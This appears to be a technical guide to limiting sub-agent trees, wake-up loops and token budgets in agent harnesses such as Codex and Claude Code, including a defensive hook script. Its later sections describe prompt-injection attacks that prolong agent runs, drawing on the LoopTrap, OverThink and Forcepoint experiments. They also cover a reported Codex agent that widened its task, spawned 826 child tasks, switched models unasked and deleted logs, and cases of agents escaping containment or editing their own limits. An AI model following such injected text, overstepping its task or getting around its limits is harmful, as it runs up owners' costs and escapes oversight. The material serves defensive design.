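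The harness should also record why the loop ended. In Trinity's chat workspace, "Done" can mean either that the stop marker appeared or that the loop used up its runs without a failed one. A loop that used all thirty of its runs to check a broken deployment would therefore show "Done". Similarly, a green status in Anthropic's run list means only that the session started and exited without an infrastructure error. In both cases, a developer still has to open the run to find out whether the work succeeded.

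## Limiting chains of sub-agents

An agent that wakes only once an hour can still be expensive if it starts a dozen sub-agents each time. A harness therefore also needs limits on how deeply agents can delegate, how many can run at once, and how many can run in total.

### How a tree of agents grows

Suppose an agent starts b sub-agents, each of those starts b more, and so on down to depth d, the number of generations below the first agent. Counting the first agent, the total is:

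1 + b + b^2 + ... + b^d

The table shows the totals for b = 6, assuming that each agent takes one turn at the $0.30 used earlier.

| Depth | Agents in total | Agents in the last generation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | $2.10 |
| 2 | 43 | 36 | $12.90 |
| 3 | 259 | 216 | $77.70 |

At depth 3, about five in six agents belong to the last generation, so lowering the depth limit to 2 removes most of the tree. Lowering b from 6 to 5 has a much smaller effect and leaves 156 agents.

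Real trees are rarely this regular, because most sub-agents do their work without delegating. The formula is more realistic when every generation receives an instruction to delegate, whether from a developer or an attacker. In Claude Code, most sub-agents load the project's `CLAUDE.md` instruction file, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. If that file tells agents to split every problem into six parts and delegate them, the sub-agents may do so too. A developer can prevent this by setting `omitClaudeMd: true` in a sub-agent's definition.

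### How a sub-agent wakes its parent

The formula counts each agent once and assumes that a parent stops delegating after its first batch. But a finished sub-agent can wake its parent, which can then start another sub-agent. In Claude Code, sub-agents started from the main conversation run in the background by default, and their results reach Claude as notifications in a later turn.

In the hypothetical pull request with the expired password, this could produce the following cycle:

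1. The parent starts a sub-agent to find out why the tests fail, and ends its turn.
2. The sub-agent misreads the log and reports a temporary network fault.
3. The report starts a new turn in the parent.
4. The parent finds the report unconvincing and starts another sub-agent to look again.

If each round takes five minutes, the parent can start 180 sub-agents between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. At $0.30 per sub-agent and $0.30 per parent turn, the night costs $108. Yet the tree never goes deeper than one generation, and only one sub-agent is open at a time.

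A wake-up counter on the parent would stop this cycle after a few rounds, as long as sub-agent results don't reset it. But it can interrupt useful work. If the parent starts six sub-agents and they finish at different times, a counter with N = 5 holds the sixth result. The harness could avoid this by collecting all six results and delivering them in one turn.

Codex similarly waits for all requested results and then gives one combined response, according to *Subagents*, OpenAI's guide from mid-2026. This saves wake-ups but also lets the parent start another batch without ending its turn. Only a cap on calls or sub-agents within the turn would stop such a cycle.

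### What each limit bounds

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | The number of generations | How many sub-agents each parent starts, at once or over time |
| Concurrency | The number of agents open at the same time | How many run one after another |
| Total started | The number of sub-agents over a whole task | How long each one runs and what it costs |
| Shared budget | The tokens, money or time the whole tree uses | Cheap actions that do lasting harm |

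A concurrency limit mostly restricts how many sub-agents can run in a given time. If at most C sub-agents can be open at once and each runs for r minutes, about C × T / r can run in T minutes. With five-minute sub-agents, a limit of six allows about 1,080 over the 15-hour night, and a limit of 20 allows about 3,600.

A concurrency limit can also deadlock a tree of sub-agents. Suppose the limit is six, and six running sub-agents each try to start a child and wait for its answer. If the harness queues the children, none can start until a parent finishes, but every parent is waiting for its child. Claude Code avoids this deadlock by refusing to start the new sub-agent and returning an error.

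OpenClaw instead limits the number of children separately for each parent. Its *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives a default maximum depth of 5 and a default limit of five active children per agent. A full tree with those settings has 3,906 agents open at once, although the computer or the model provider would presumably fail long before that. OpenClaw also limits each parent to eight running children, but a parent never reaches that limit with the default of five active children. Setting `maxSpawnDepth` to 2 reduces the full tree to 31 agents, and setting it to 1 reduces it to six.

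Stopping a parent agent should also stop all the sub-agents below it, because any left running can keep spending money after the developer believes the work has ended. OpenClaw cancels a parent's descendants along with it. If it can't cancel every child during a conversation reset, it reports a failure before it clears anything.

### Sub-agent settings in Codex

According to OpenAI's mid-2026 guide, Codex has a default depth limit of 1 (`agents.max_depth`), so the first agent can start sub-agents but they can't start their own. OpenAI advises keeping that limit unless a task specifically needs more depth, because a deeper tree can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated rounds of new sub-agents. A separate setting, `agents.max_threads`, limits Codex to six open threads by default.

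These defaults still allow any number of sub-agents one after another, provided Codex closes old threads before opening new ones. For example, the experimental tool `spawn_agents_on_csv` starts one sub-agent for each row of a table, so a thousand rows lead to a thousand sub-agents at depth 1. Each can run for up to 30 minutes by default, so the batch could take more than three days with six running at a time.

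In OpenAI's example, the user also asks Codex to create the table, so the model sets the number of rows. The developer should check the row count before the batch starts.

The setting names changed during 2026. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a Chinese-language sample configuration page from September, calls the concurrency limit `agents.max_concurrent_threads_per_session`. The sample sets it to six, not counting the main thread. According to a comment in the sample, Codex chooses a default if the developer leaves the setting out. `max_depth` no longer appears among the agent settings, but the sample doesn't cover all of Codex's settings, so the depth limit may still exist. A developer can check by asking a sub-agent in the installed version to start another.

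OpenAI's guide also says that Codex starts sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks. According to *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026), the harness tells the model not to start sub-agents without such a request in the default mode, `explicitRequestOnly`. In `proactive` mode, it tells the model to delegate when parallel work would help.

Both are instructions, so they influence the model but don't enforce a limit. To make delegation impossible, a developer can set `enabled = false` under `[agents]`, which turns off the tools.

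Vaughan blames proactive mode for a problem one user reported in June 2026. The user counted 248 sessions created over two days and estimated that parallel work used up a weekly allowance 20 to 50 times faster than normal. The user also reported 632 simultaneous log entries, but these probably don't correspond to separate agents, since there were far fewer sessions. The sessions averaged only about five an hour, which a limit of six open threads would easily allow.

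### A token budget for the whole tree

A shared budget can catch a tree that stays within its depth and concurrency limits. In Codex, this is `features.rollout_budget`. Every thread in the session, including each sub-agent, charges its tokens to the same account. OpenAI's sample configuration describes the feature as under development and off by default, so the developer has to turn it on and choose a limit:

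```toml
[features.rollout_budget]
enabled = true
limit_tokens = 500000
sampling_token_weight = 1.0
prefill_token_weight = 0.1
```

The weights control how much sampling tokens (those the model writes) and prefill tokens (those it reads) count toward the limit. Both weights are worth setting explicitly because accounts of the defaults conflict. Vaughan gives 0.1 for tokens read, while OpenAI's sample gives 1.0 for both kinds. A response that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000 counts as 12,000 tokens with the first setting and 102,000 with the second.

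When the limit is reached, each thread can finish its current response and stops when it next records its usage, according to *abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)* by rka-oai (2026), who wrote this part of Codex. Vaughan estimates the overshoot as the number of active threads times the length of a response, so ten threads writing 2,000 tokens each can exceed the limit by 20,000 tokens.

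That estimate leaves out the tokens each response reads. If each of the ten responses also reads 100,000 tokens and Codex counts all of them toward the limit, the overshoot can reach 120,000 with a reading weight of 0.1, or 1.02 million with a weight of 1.0, which is about twice the limit in the example.

When choosing a limit, Vaughan adds the possible overshoot to the expected usage so that the budget is less likely to cut off useful work. But a developer with a fixed maximum should subtract the possible overshoot from that maximum instead, because usage can exceed the limit by that amount.

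When the budget runs out, all the threads stop at about the same time, possibly leaving half-finished edits in several places. Codex sends each thread reminders as the balance falls, which gives the agents a chance to wrap up. As of September 2026, however, Vaughan found no command or other built-in way for the developer to look up the remaining balance.

The budget also isn't divided among the sub-agents, so one stuck sub-agent can use up what the others need. A harness could reserve part of the budget for the parent's final summary, or cap each sub-agent at a fraction of the total.

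Many agent frameworks don't enforce a token budget. *Token Budget Overruns* (Vaughan, 2026) summarizes Khan's catalogue of 63 budget overruns across 21 frameworks. Khan found that most frameworks treat the budget as an advisory counter, which records overruns but doesn't prevent them. A simple test of enforcement is to set a tiny budget, start two sub-agents, and see whether both stop.

### Sub-agent settings in Claude Code

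Claude Code allows more nesting than Codex's mid-2026 defaults. In its current documentation, Anthropic gives these limits:

- **Depth:** sub-agents can exist up to three layers below the main conversation. `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH` changes this, and a value of 1 turns nesting off.
- **Concurrency:** when 20 sub-agents are running, Claude can't start another until the number falls. `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_CONCURRENT_SUBAGENTS` changes this.
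- **Total:** there is no limit on how many sub-agents Claude can start in a session.

At the depth limit, most sub-agents lose the `Agent` tool, so they do the work themselves. At the concurrency limit, an attempt to start another sub-agent fails, and Claude gets an error message with an instruction not to retry.

Claude Code doesn't enforce the concurrency limit in sessions that use the ultracode setting, and agent teams and workflows have their own limits. Claude can resume a finished sub-agent by sending it a message. The resumed sub-agent counts toward the limit, but the harness doesn't check for room before resuming it, so the number running can rise above 20.

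Resuming also weakens `maxTurns`, the cap on a single sub-agent's model calls. When a sub-agent reaches the cap, Claude receives its partial output and can resume it, so a sub-agent with `maxTurns` set to 50 may still make more than 50 calls. A developer can stop a sub-agent more reliably by hand, because Claude Code then refuses Claude's messages to it.

Claude Code doesn't give ordinary sub-agents its `ScheduleWakeup` tool, so they can't run self-paced loops. Forked sub-agents are an exception because they start with a copy of the parent's conversation and tools. Ordinary background sub-agents can still run background commands, and Claude Code notifies them when those commands end.

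A developer can write `Agent(worker, researcher)` in an agent's tool list to allow only those two types of sub-agent, but this works only when the agent runs the main conversation. In a sub-agent's own definition, Claude Code ignores the list of types and lets the sub-agent start any type within the depth limit. To prevent a sub-agent from delegating, the developer has to leave `Agent` out of its tool list or add `Agent` to `disallowedTools`.

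A developer can add the missing total limit with a hook. The following sketch allows 20 starts per session:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
id=$(jq -r '.session_id')
dir="$HOME/.subagent-count/$id"
mkdir -p "$dir"
for i in $(seq 1 20); do
  mkdir "$dir/$i" 2>/dev/null && exit 0
done
echo "Blocked: this session has used its 20 sub-agents" >&2
exit 2
```

The developer registers the script in `settings.json` as a `PreToolUse` hook for the `Agent` tool. Hooks in that file also run when sub-agents call tools, so the script counts nested sub-agents too. The script creates one numbered folder for each new sub-agent. The computer can create a folder with a given name only once, so two sub-agents started at the same time can't get the same number.

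The script doesn't count resumed sub-agents, and an agent with shell access could get around the limit by deleting the folders. If the developer forgets to make the script executable, the hook fails without blocking anything. The developer can quickly check that it works by changing 20 to 2 and asking Claude for three sub-agents.

These counts also may not include anything an agent starts outside the harness's own tool. For example, an agent with shell access may be able to run `claude -p` or `codex exec`, which starts a separate session that probably has fresh limits. A developer who relies on sub-agent limits should block such commands or enforce a spending limit on the account.

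### The report of 826 child tasks

The Codex user who reported a $78,000 bill appears to have had no overall limit on sub-agents or spending. According to Cross, the user asked the agent on July 10, 2026 to check a product's interface. The agent expanded the job into backend infrastructure, login systems, audits and release work, and started 826 child tasks. It also switched from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra without asking. *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)* (Willison, 2026) describes Ultra as a mode that uses sub-agents aggressively.

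The figures are best treated as one user's allegation. The story appeared on Auton AI News, a small site, and the article doesn't name the user or quote OpenAI's response to this case. Most of the logs are also missing because the agent reportedly deleted them.

The figures are also hard to reconcile. The article attributes 147.9 billion tokens to just 104 tasks. Peter Steinberger's team paid an average of about $2.16 per million tokens, based on figures from Tom's Hardware, and would have paid about $0.50 without the faster mode. At those prices, the 104 tasks would have cost between $74,000 and $320,000, which leaves little or nothing for the other 722. Different models and caching could explain some of this, or the local counters may have counted the same tokens more than once.

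If the account is roughly right, the limits would have helped to very different degrees:

- **Depth limit:** Cross writes that no recursion limit was in place, although OpenAI's guide from about that time gives a default depth of 1. The user had an alpha version, which may have behaved differently. But even a working limit of 1 would have allowed all 826 tasks if the first agent started them itself.
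- **Concurrency limit:** with six open at a time, 826 tasks take about 138 rounds. At ten minutes per round, that is 23 hours. The limit would have given the user more time to notice but wouldn't have stopped the agent.
- **Total limit:** the reported bill averages about $94 per task, so a limit of 50 would have held it to roughly $4,700.
- **Shared budget:** even a limit of one billion tokens would have been less than 1% of what the 104 tasks reportedly used. It would have worked only if the child tasks belonged to the same session.

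A cap on the account would have helped no matter how the agent arranged the tasks, but Cross reports that the user had none. Restricting the choice of models might also have reduced the bill. OpenAI's newer `default_subagent_model` setting doesn't restrict that choice, because an agent can override it by naming a model when it starts a sub-agent.

### Passing a count from parent to child

The harness can pass a count of self-started turns from each step to whatever that step starts, so that a new sub-agent doesn't get a fresh allowance.

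Internet packets carry a count of this kind. If two routers each list the other as the next hop to a destination, they can pass a packet back and forth forever. To prevent this, every IPv6 packet carries a hop limit, a number from 0 to 255. Under RFC 8200, the IPv6 specification, each router that forwards the packet lowers the number by one, and a router discards the packet when the number reaches zero. No router has to detect the loop or have a record of the packet's whole route.

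AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs in response to events, limits how many times a program can trigger itself. A typical mistake is a program that writes its result to the same queue that starts it. Lambda tracks these chains with a tracing header passed with each event. According to Amazon's documentation, after about 16 runs in one chain, Lambda stops the next run and notifies the account's owner. Developers who want the recursion can turn the check off.

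A depth limit also uses an inherited count, since each child's depth is its parent's depth plus one. But the count increases only when an agent starts a sub-agent. When a sub-agent wakes its parent, the parent is still at depth 0 and can start another sub-agent, so the cycle can continue indefinitely.

To stop the cycle, the count has to pass upward as well. Suppose a message from the developer gives the first turn an allowance of six steps:

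| Step | Allowance left |
|---|---|
| The developer's message starts a turn in the parent | 6 |
| The parent starts the first sub-agent | 5 |
| Its result wakes the parent | 4 |
| The parent starts the second sub-agent | 3 |
| Its result wakes the parent | 2 |
| The parent starts the third sub-agent | 1 |
| Its result wakes the parent | 0 |

When a result's count is zero, the parent can read the result and report to the developer, but it can't start anything else. If several results arrive together, the harness should use the lowest count.

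An inherited count limits the length of each chain but not the number of chains. If every turn of the parent starts six sub-agents, and each result wakes the parent separately, a limit of three permits 6, then 36, then 216 sub-agents, as many as in a tree of depth 3. Delivering the results of each batch in a single turn reduces the total from 258 to 18. Lambda's limit of about 16 would be far too high for agents that fan out this way without batching.

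The harness can limit the total number of sub-agents by labeling every descendant with the first agent's ID and keeping one counter for that ID. If the agents run on different machines and can't easily share a counter, a parent can divide its allowance among its children. For example, a parent that may start 40 sub-agents could start four and let each start nine more. However the children divide their shares, the total can't exceed 40. But one branch can run out while another has allowance left, unless children return what they don't need.

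The harness should keep these counts in its own records, because an agent could drop or change a number that appears only in its prompt. OpenClaw records each child's position in the tree when it creates the child, and applies the current depth limit to existing sessions too. If a developer lowers the limit while a tree is running, sub-agents that are now too deep lose the tools for starting others.

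An inherited count can also get lost outside the harness. If the agent comments on a pull request and the code-hosting site reports the comment as a new event, the event usually arrives without a count. For runs started this way, the harness needs a limit that doesn't depend on knowing which run came before, such as a daily cap on runs.

### What tight limits cost

Tight limits can slow down or prevent useful work, especially when a task divides into independent parts. Suppose a developer wants to review 60 modules, each of which takes a sub-agent ten minutes. One sub-agent would take ten hours, six working in parallel would take 100 minutes, and 20 would take half an hour. Model usage is about the same each way, so a lower concurrency limit makes the review slower but saves little money if the set of modules is fixed.

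In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in Codex usage data that more than 10% of users manage three or more concurrent agents at some point each week. Some of these agents may be separate sessions rather than sub-agents, but a strict limit on both would get in these users' way.

There is less evidence that parallel agents produce better results. Willison gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra the same game prompt he had given Claude Fable 5, and thought Ultra's game was much better. But this was one game, and he compared two different models, so the sub-agents may not explain the difference. A fairer test would run the same model on many tasks, with and without sub-agents, on the same token budget.

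A depth limit of 1 is usually less restrictive than it seems, because the first agent can often start all the workers itself. The main disadvantage is that the first agent also has to read every report. With 36 workers and 2,000 tokens per report, that adds 72,000 tokens to its conversation. If six sub-agents each supervise six workers and summarize their findings, the first agent reads only 12,000. A second layer therefore makes sense for large jobs. It also makes sense in a case Anthropic suggests, where a reviewer starts a separate sub-agent to verify each finding.

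A limit on the total number of sub-agents is the most likely to stop useful work outright, so the developer should base it on the task. If the pull request has three unrelated test failures, three sub-agents at depth 1 are enough, and a total of six allows one retry for each. For the 60 modules, a total of 70 would allow some retries. When a job needs more sub-agents than the limit allows, the harness can show the developer what they have found so far and ask whether to allow another batch.

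## Attackers who keep an agent running

Attackers cause some loops deliberately. The agent in the hypothetical pull request reads test logs, comments and web pages, and anyone who can write in one of these can try to keep the agent working. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Here the attacker only wants to stop the agent from finishing, so that its owner pays for the extra work or can't use the agent for anything else.

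### How outside text prolongs a run

The attacker's text can persuade the model that its task is unfinished, for example with a false progress report or an invented rule that requires more checks. The attacker can also keep giving the agent new material to follow, for example with a page that links to ten related pages, each of which links to ten more. Every step then brings something new, so a no-progress check that looks for repeated replies won't trigger.

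A false error message can also keep an agent running. The pull-request agent mistook an expired password for a network fault, and someone who can write to its log could cause the same mistake on purpose. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a paper that proposes a defense against such attacks, describes a test that blocks the agent's tool call and returns a fake time-out with an instruction to retry. The retries had no side effects because the blocked calls never reached the tool. A real attacker could let an order go through and then report a time-out, and the agent might place the order twice. The harness can prevent this by attaching an ID to each action, if the receiving service ignores repeated IDs.

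Some attacks add no steps. *Clawdrain* (2026) summarizes one, OverThink, that hides difficult decoy problems in retrieved text so that the model spends more computation on reasoning. A cap on the number of calls can't catch this, so the harness also needs to cap the tokens the model may write in each call. *Clawdrain* also mentions an earlier experiment in which messages from a malicious tool sustained a long, costly chain of calls while the final answer stayed correct, so an owner who looked only at the answer would not notice the attack.

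An attacker can also prolong the outer loop. If an attacker writes on a web page that some results will be ready in an hour, an agent that schedules its own wake-ups may wake every hour to check. A self-paced Claude Code loop could continue this way until it expires after seven days. Those 168 wake-ups would cost $50.40 at the $0.30 per turn assumed earlier. A judge model may not prevent this, because a judge that reads the agent's conversation may also read the attacker's text.

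### The LoopTrap experiments

The most detailed measurements are in *LoopTrap*, by Xu, Zhu and colleagues (May 2026). The researchers tested agents built on eight models with 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. They wrote ten attack templates, filled them in for each task and ran every combination five times, for 3,000 runs per model. They then divided the number of steps an agent took under attack by the number it took without an attack.

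With these fixed templates, the agents took 2.33 times as many steps on average. The researchers also built LoopTrap, a program that tailors the attack. It tests how an agent responds to different kinds of pressure, writes text to suit the agent and the task, and revises the text if the attack fails. Tailored attacks raised the average to 3.57 times as many steps, with a peak of 25 times, and the agents used 3.93 times as many tokens.

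| Model | Steps with fixed templates | Steps with tailored attacks | Tailored attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.50× | 3.87× | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 3.36× | 4.07× | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.08× | 3.73× | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08× | 4.22× | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95× | 2.49× | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74× | 4.31× | 88.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.73× | 3.34× | 86.7% |
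| GLM-5 | 1.31× | 2.61× | 71.8% |

Resistance to the fixed templates didn't predict resistance to tailored attacks. Gemini 3 Pro was among the least affected models in the first test and the most affected in the second. A developer who tries a few standard attacks and sees little effect therefore shouldn't conclude much from that. (The paper is inconsistent about the first test. Its text names GPT-4o as the most affected model and Gemini 3 Pro as the least, while its detailed results show GPT-4o mini and GLM-5.)

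LoopTrap's average success rate was 86.3%, counting an attack as successful if it more than doubled the number of steps. LoopTrap had up to 20 rounds of three attempts for each task, and it could read the agent's reasoning and actions between attempts. An attacker who plants text on a web page can't watch a stranger's agent like this, but could rehearse on a copy of the same agent. The tools were simulated, and all but one of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to agents in use now.

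Agents also resisted better on tasks where they could check whether they had finished. For example, templates that imitated an official instruction multiplied the steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics. This is a reason to give the pull-request agent the goal "the tests pass" rather than "the code is thoroughly reviewed", though an attacker who can make the tests fail can still keep the agent running.

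Xu and colleagues tested no defenses. They suggest having a separate module check the agent's progress against objective criteria before letting it continue, and keeping trusted instructions strictly apart from retrieved text. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these ideas against an attacker who knows about them.

If token use determines the price, an average attack of this kind raises the cost of a turn by only $0.88, from $0.30 to $1.18. A cap set for the longest normal job may never trigger. With a cap of 50 calls, an attack that stretches a 12-call job to 43 goes unnoticed, and an agent that does a thousand such jobs a day costs about $880 a day more. To catch this, a developer can record the usual number of calls for each type of job and set an alarm at, say, twice that number.

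### Forcepoint's simulation of an endless source

Forcepoint, which sells data security products, simulated the other kind of attack in September 2026. According to SC Media, a research agent consulted a poisoned source that returned an inflated list of related topics each time, and the agent's own instructions were to investigate related items. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls and spent $10. With a call budget, a depth limit and an automatic cut-off for sudden growth in the number of tasks, it made one call and spent $0.02.

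These numbers are only illustrative. Forcepoint capped the demonstration at 500 calls and assumed a price of $0.02 per call, which together give the $10. The source was a simulated lookup, not a live website, and Forcepoint said it had not yet seen a real case of this attack.

Such a list can still grow faster than the agent works through it. If the agent starts with one topic, looks up one per call, and gets ten new topics each time, 4,501 topics are waiting after 500 calls. A depth limit helps if the harness records how many links separate each topic from the original question. If the agent keeps all the topics on one flat list, only a cap on the number of calls is sure to stop it.

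Forcepoint applied all three limits together, so the simulation can't show which one mattered. An agent stopped after one call also may not have completed any useful research. A fairer test would include an honest source with many related topics and measure how often the cut-off stops legitimate work.

### OWASP's ranking of the risk

The Forcepoint scenario comes from the list of top risks for language-model applications that OWASP (2026) published in August. The relevant entry, "unbounded consumption", covers applications that let others use excessive amounts of a model's computing. The risks include high bills, blocked services and copying a model by querying it many times. The entry rose from tenth in 2025 to sixth in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

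The move to sixth place is mainly evidence of what practitioners worry about, and doesn't show that such attacks have become more common. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP analyzed thousands of incidents for this edition, but that a community vote is still the main basis for the ranking. The vote and the incident data can differ a lot, as with prompt injection, which ranks first but wouldn't have made the top ten by incidents alone. OWASP's explanation, which may be right, is that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

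### Checking a trigger before it starts a turn

An attacker who can start new turns can keep an agent running without prolonging any one of them, so a harness that accepts outside events should check each event before the model sees it. Grida's specification treats every trigger as a trust boundary and sets out these checks. The table lists its main requirements and the problems each could prevent for the pull-request agent.

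| Requirement | Problem it could prevent |
|---|---|
| An outside source proves its identity with a signature or a credential tied to one configuration | A stranger poses as the test server |
| The configuration fixes the target session, and a request can't choose another | Someone with a stolen credential wakes the developer's other agents |
| The harness records the origin of every input | A test result passes for a message from the developer and resets the wake-up counter |
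| The harness drops duplicate deliveries | An attacker resends one genuine test result all night |
| The harness drops events above the source's rate limit | Hundreds of comments build up a queue of turns |
| Persistent triggers expire, and a person can see and revoke them | A forgotten trigger still works months after the project ends |

Triggered work also has to use the same queue as a person's messages. It can't interrupt a running turn, start a second one in parallel or jump ahead in the queue. It waits if the developer has paused the session or the agent is waiting for an answer to a required question.

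Revoking a trigger stops future events but doesn't cancel work that the harness has already accepted, so during an attack the developer also has to stop that work. The check for duplicates also has a gap, because it depends on the source giving each delivery an ID.

Grida's specification includes rules for external triggers, but Grida doesn't offer these yet, so the rules haven't been used in its own product. Grida currently has child tasks and, where the client allows them, scheduled wake-ups. The specification leaves the exact rate limits and expiry times to whoever builds the host.

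Even a perfect check of the sender does not prevent the LoopTrap attack. If a stranger writes a malicious comment on the pull request, the code-hosting site sends a correctly signed event that contains the comment. The signature proves which service sent the event, but not that the text is safe to follow. One way to reduce this risk is to pass the agent only the facts it needs, such as the test's name and whether it passed, and leave out free text that strangers can write.

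### When nobody is there to approve

Many harnesses ask a person before the agent does something risky. If a trigger starts a turn at 3 a.m., nobody will answer. Grida requires the harness either to deny the action or return it as waiting for input. A harness that approves the action after a few minutes without an answer would let an attacker do more at night than during the day.

Suppose an attacker posts a comment that convinces the pull-request agent it must replace the test server's password to finish. Under Grida's rule, the harness refuses the request or holds it until the developer arrives at 9 a.m. The agent may then try to replace the password another way, so refused actions should count toward the turn's limit on calls.

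Grida also forbids a trigger from widening the agent's permissions, and recommends narrower permissions for work that an outside source starts. For example, the agent could read the code and draft a fix at night but not push it. The rule has no effect if the developer has already approved everything, as with Copilot CLI's `--yolo` option. The harness then doesn't ask for approval, whether or not the developer is there.

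This strictness delays useful work, and some developers will grant broad permissions in advance so that they don't find the agent stalled every morning. A short list of approved actions, such as rerunning the tests up to five times, is better because it removes the most common delays without approving actions nobody has thought about.

### Keeping limits out of the agent's reach

An instruction such as "stop after 20 steps" and an attacker's claim that the rule no longer applies both reach the model as text, so the model could follow either one. A counter in the harness instead compares the number of steps with the limit in code, and text on a web page doesn't affect the result.

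OWASP advises developers to assume in their designs that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In its guidance on agents for businesses, OpenAI also treats the text an agent reads as untrusted and calls for limits that apply before harm occurs. Ziv Karliner, who heads the security company Pillar Security, makes a similar argument about permissions in SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*. He says that changing a supplier's bank details, for example, should require separate authorization, even if the agent concludes that the change would resolve an invoice discrepancy. His company has an interest in this advice, but his reasoning is sound regardless.

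A limit in the harness isn't enough if the agent can change the harness. A coding agent with shell access may be able to delete a stored count or resume its own parked session. If the harness reads the limit from a settings file in the project, the agent can edit that file, and so can an outsider whose pull request someone merges. The settings, the count and the resume command should therefore belong to a different user account from the agent's, or be on a different machine. If progress resets the count, an attacker can fake progress to reset it, so the harness also needs a cap that never resets during the task.

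Separation can also fail. Karliner describes how models in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped containment and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. Those tests ran with reduced safeguards, so they don't represent an ordinary business deployment. But Pillar's researchers also presented seven cases in which agents in popular coding tools escaped restricted environments through trusted software outside them. A spending cap that the model provider enforces is a useful second barrier because it still applies if the agent gains control of the developer's computer.

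### How an attacker can use a cap to stop useful work

A strict cap also lets an attacker stop the agent by using up its allowance. Suppose the pull-request agent wakes for every new comment and the wake-up counter allows five self-started turns. At 6:05 p.m., a stranger posts five comments, spaced so that each starts a turn. The harness then holds the test result that arrives at 6:12 until the developer returns at 9 a.m. At $0.30 per turn, the attack costs the team only $1.50 in model use, but it delays the work by almost 15 hours.

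Ordinary online services have long had this problem. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes an attacker who sends so many requests that legitimate users can't get through. With an agent, the attacker may need far fewer requests, because the cap is deliberately low.

In Forcepoint's simulation, the protected agent stopped after one call, which saved $9.98. But if the attacker's aim was to prevent the research, a single poisoned page achieved that for two cents. A better response would be to stop following that source and continue with the others. For instance, the harness could follow at most five related topics from any one source and ask a person before allowing more.

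TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports Forcepoint's advice to set separate budgets for each API key, user and team. Triggers can have separate budgets too. For the pull request, the harness could allow 40 self-started turns a day and let strangers' comments start at most ten of them. A flood of comments would then leave 30 turns for test results and colleagues' messages. All strangers should share the ten, because an attacker can easily create more accounts. The counter for consecutive turns needs to be split in a similar way, or five comments would still block the next test result.

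Limits that cover different periods also have to be checked against each other. Grida calls for a rate limit on each source and recommends a cap on triggered work for the whole account. If a source may start ten turns an hour and the account allows 40 a day, one source can use up the day's allowance in four hours while staying within its own limit. Each source therefore needs a daily limit well below the account's.

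A person should still be able to use the agent after its automatic allowance runs out. A wake-up counter allows this because a message from the developer resets it. But when a shared API key reaches its spending cap, the provider refuses the developer's requests along with the agent's. Using separate keys for automatic and manual work avoids this problem.

How strict the limit should be depends on what happens when the agent stops. A low cap makes sense for an agent working on a pull request, because a stalled pull request is only a nuisance. But if an agent watches for break-ins, an intruder benefits when it reaches its limit. For that job, the harness should alert a person as soon as the allowance runs low, and a simple program that needs no model should keep watching after the agent stops.

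## Checking that the limits hold

A developer can set every limit described so far and still have an agent that runs all night. A limit stops a loop only if it's on the feedback path, where every new round has to pass it. For example, a cap of 50 model calls per turn doesn't stop a timer from starting the next turn, and a limit on wake-ups doesn't stop a loop inside a single turn.

### Limits that exist only in the settings

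Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report in *Bounded Loops* that their own harness did not always enforce its time limits. All 69 of its ready-made loops declared a maximum running time, which the harness validated, displayed and recorded. But it compared the elapsed time with the limit only between attempts. One loop with a 120-second limit spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt, and stopped only because of an unrelated default setting.

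Fixing this exposed a second mistake. In 65 of the loops, the time limit was 60 seconds for ten attempts. The demonstration worker needed about 0.4 seconds per attempt, so no test had reached the limit. Real agents took a median of 48.3 seconds per turn, so the limit would have stopped most real runs during the first or second attempt.

For each limit, the researchers now ask which test would fail if they deleted the enforcement. If none would, the limit may be stated but not enforced.

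### How IAL-SCAN looks for uncovered paths

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-SCAN, a program that searches an agent's source code for feedback paths that no limit covers, without running the agent. The paper defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers model calls, tool calls, agent runs or workflow steps without an effective stopping condition. Such a loop might still end by luck, for example because the model stops asking for tools.

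A search for ordinary programming loops would miss many of these paths, because agent frameworks hide them. In LangGraph, for instance, a developer connects steps in a graph, and the framework runs one after another without a direct call in the developer's code. IAL-SCAN therefore works in stages:

1. It translates the project's Python files into a common description of model calls, tool calls, loops, retries, saved state, exits and limits. It has rules for eight frameworks.
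2. It builds a graph of which steps can lead to which, and finds groups of steps that can all reach one another. Each group is a possible feedback path.
3. It drops paths that the agent can't reach or that do nothing costly, along with common harmless loops, such as reading a long list page by page.
4. It works out what decides whether another round begins: fixed code, the model's output, a tool result, an error or something outside the program.
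5. It checks whether a limit applies to that decision or to the whole path.
6. A language model reviews the remaining candidates. It can remove candidates but not add any.

The fifth stage of IAL-SCAN checks whether a limit covers each repeating path. Suppose one agent writes a report and a second evaluates it and sends it back. A cap of ten turns on the writer limits the work on each draft but not the number of drafts, so IAL-SCAN treats the outer path between the two agents as uncovered. It also looks for limits that someone has disabled or that the path bypasses. It accepts limits that depend on a configuration setting, so a developer still has to check the value in the deployed version.

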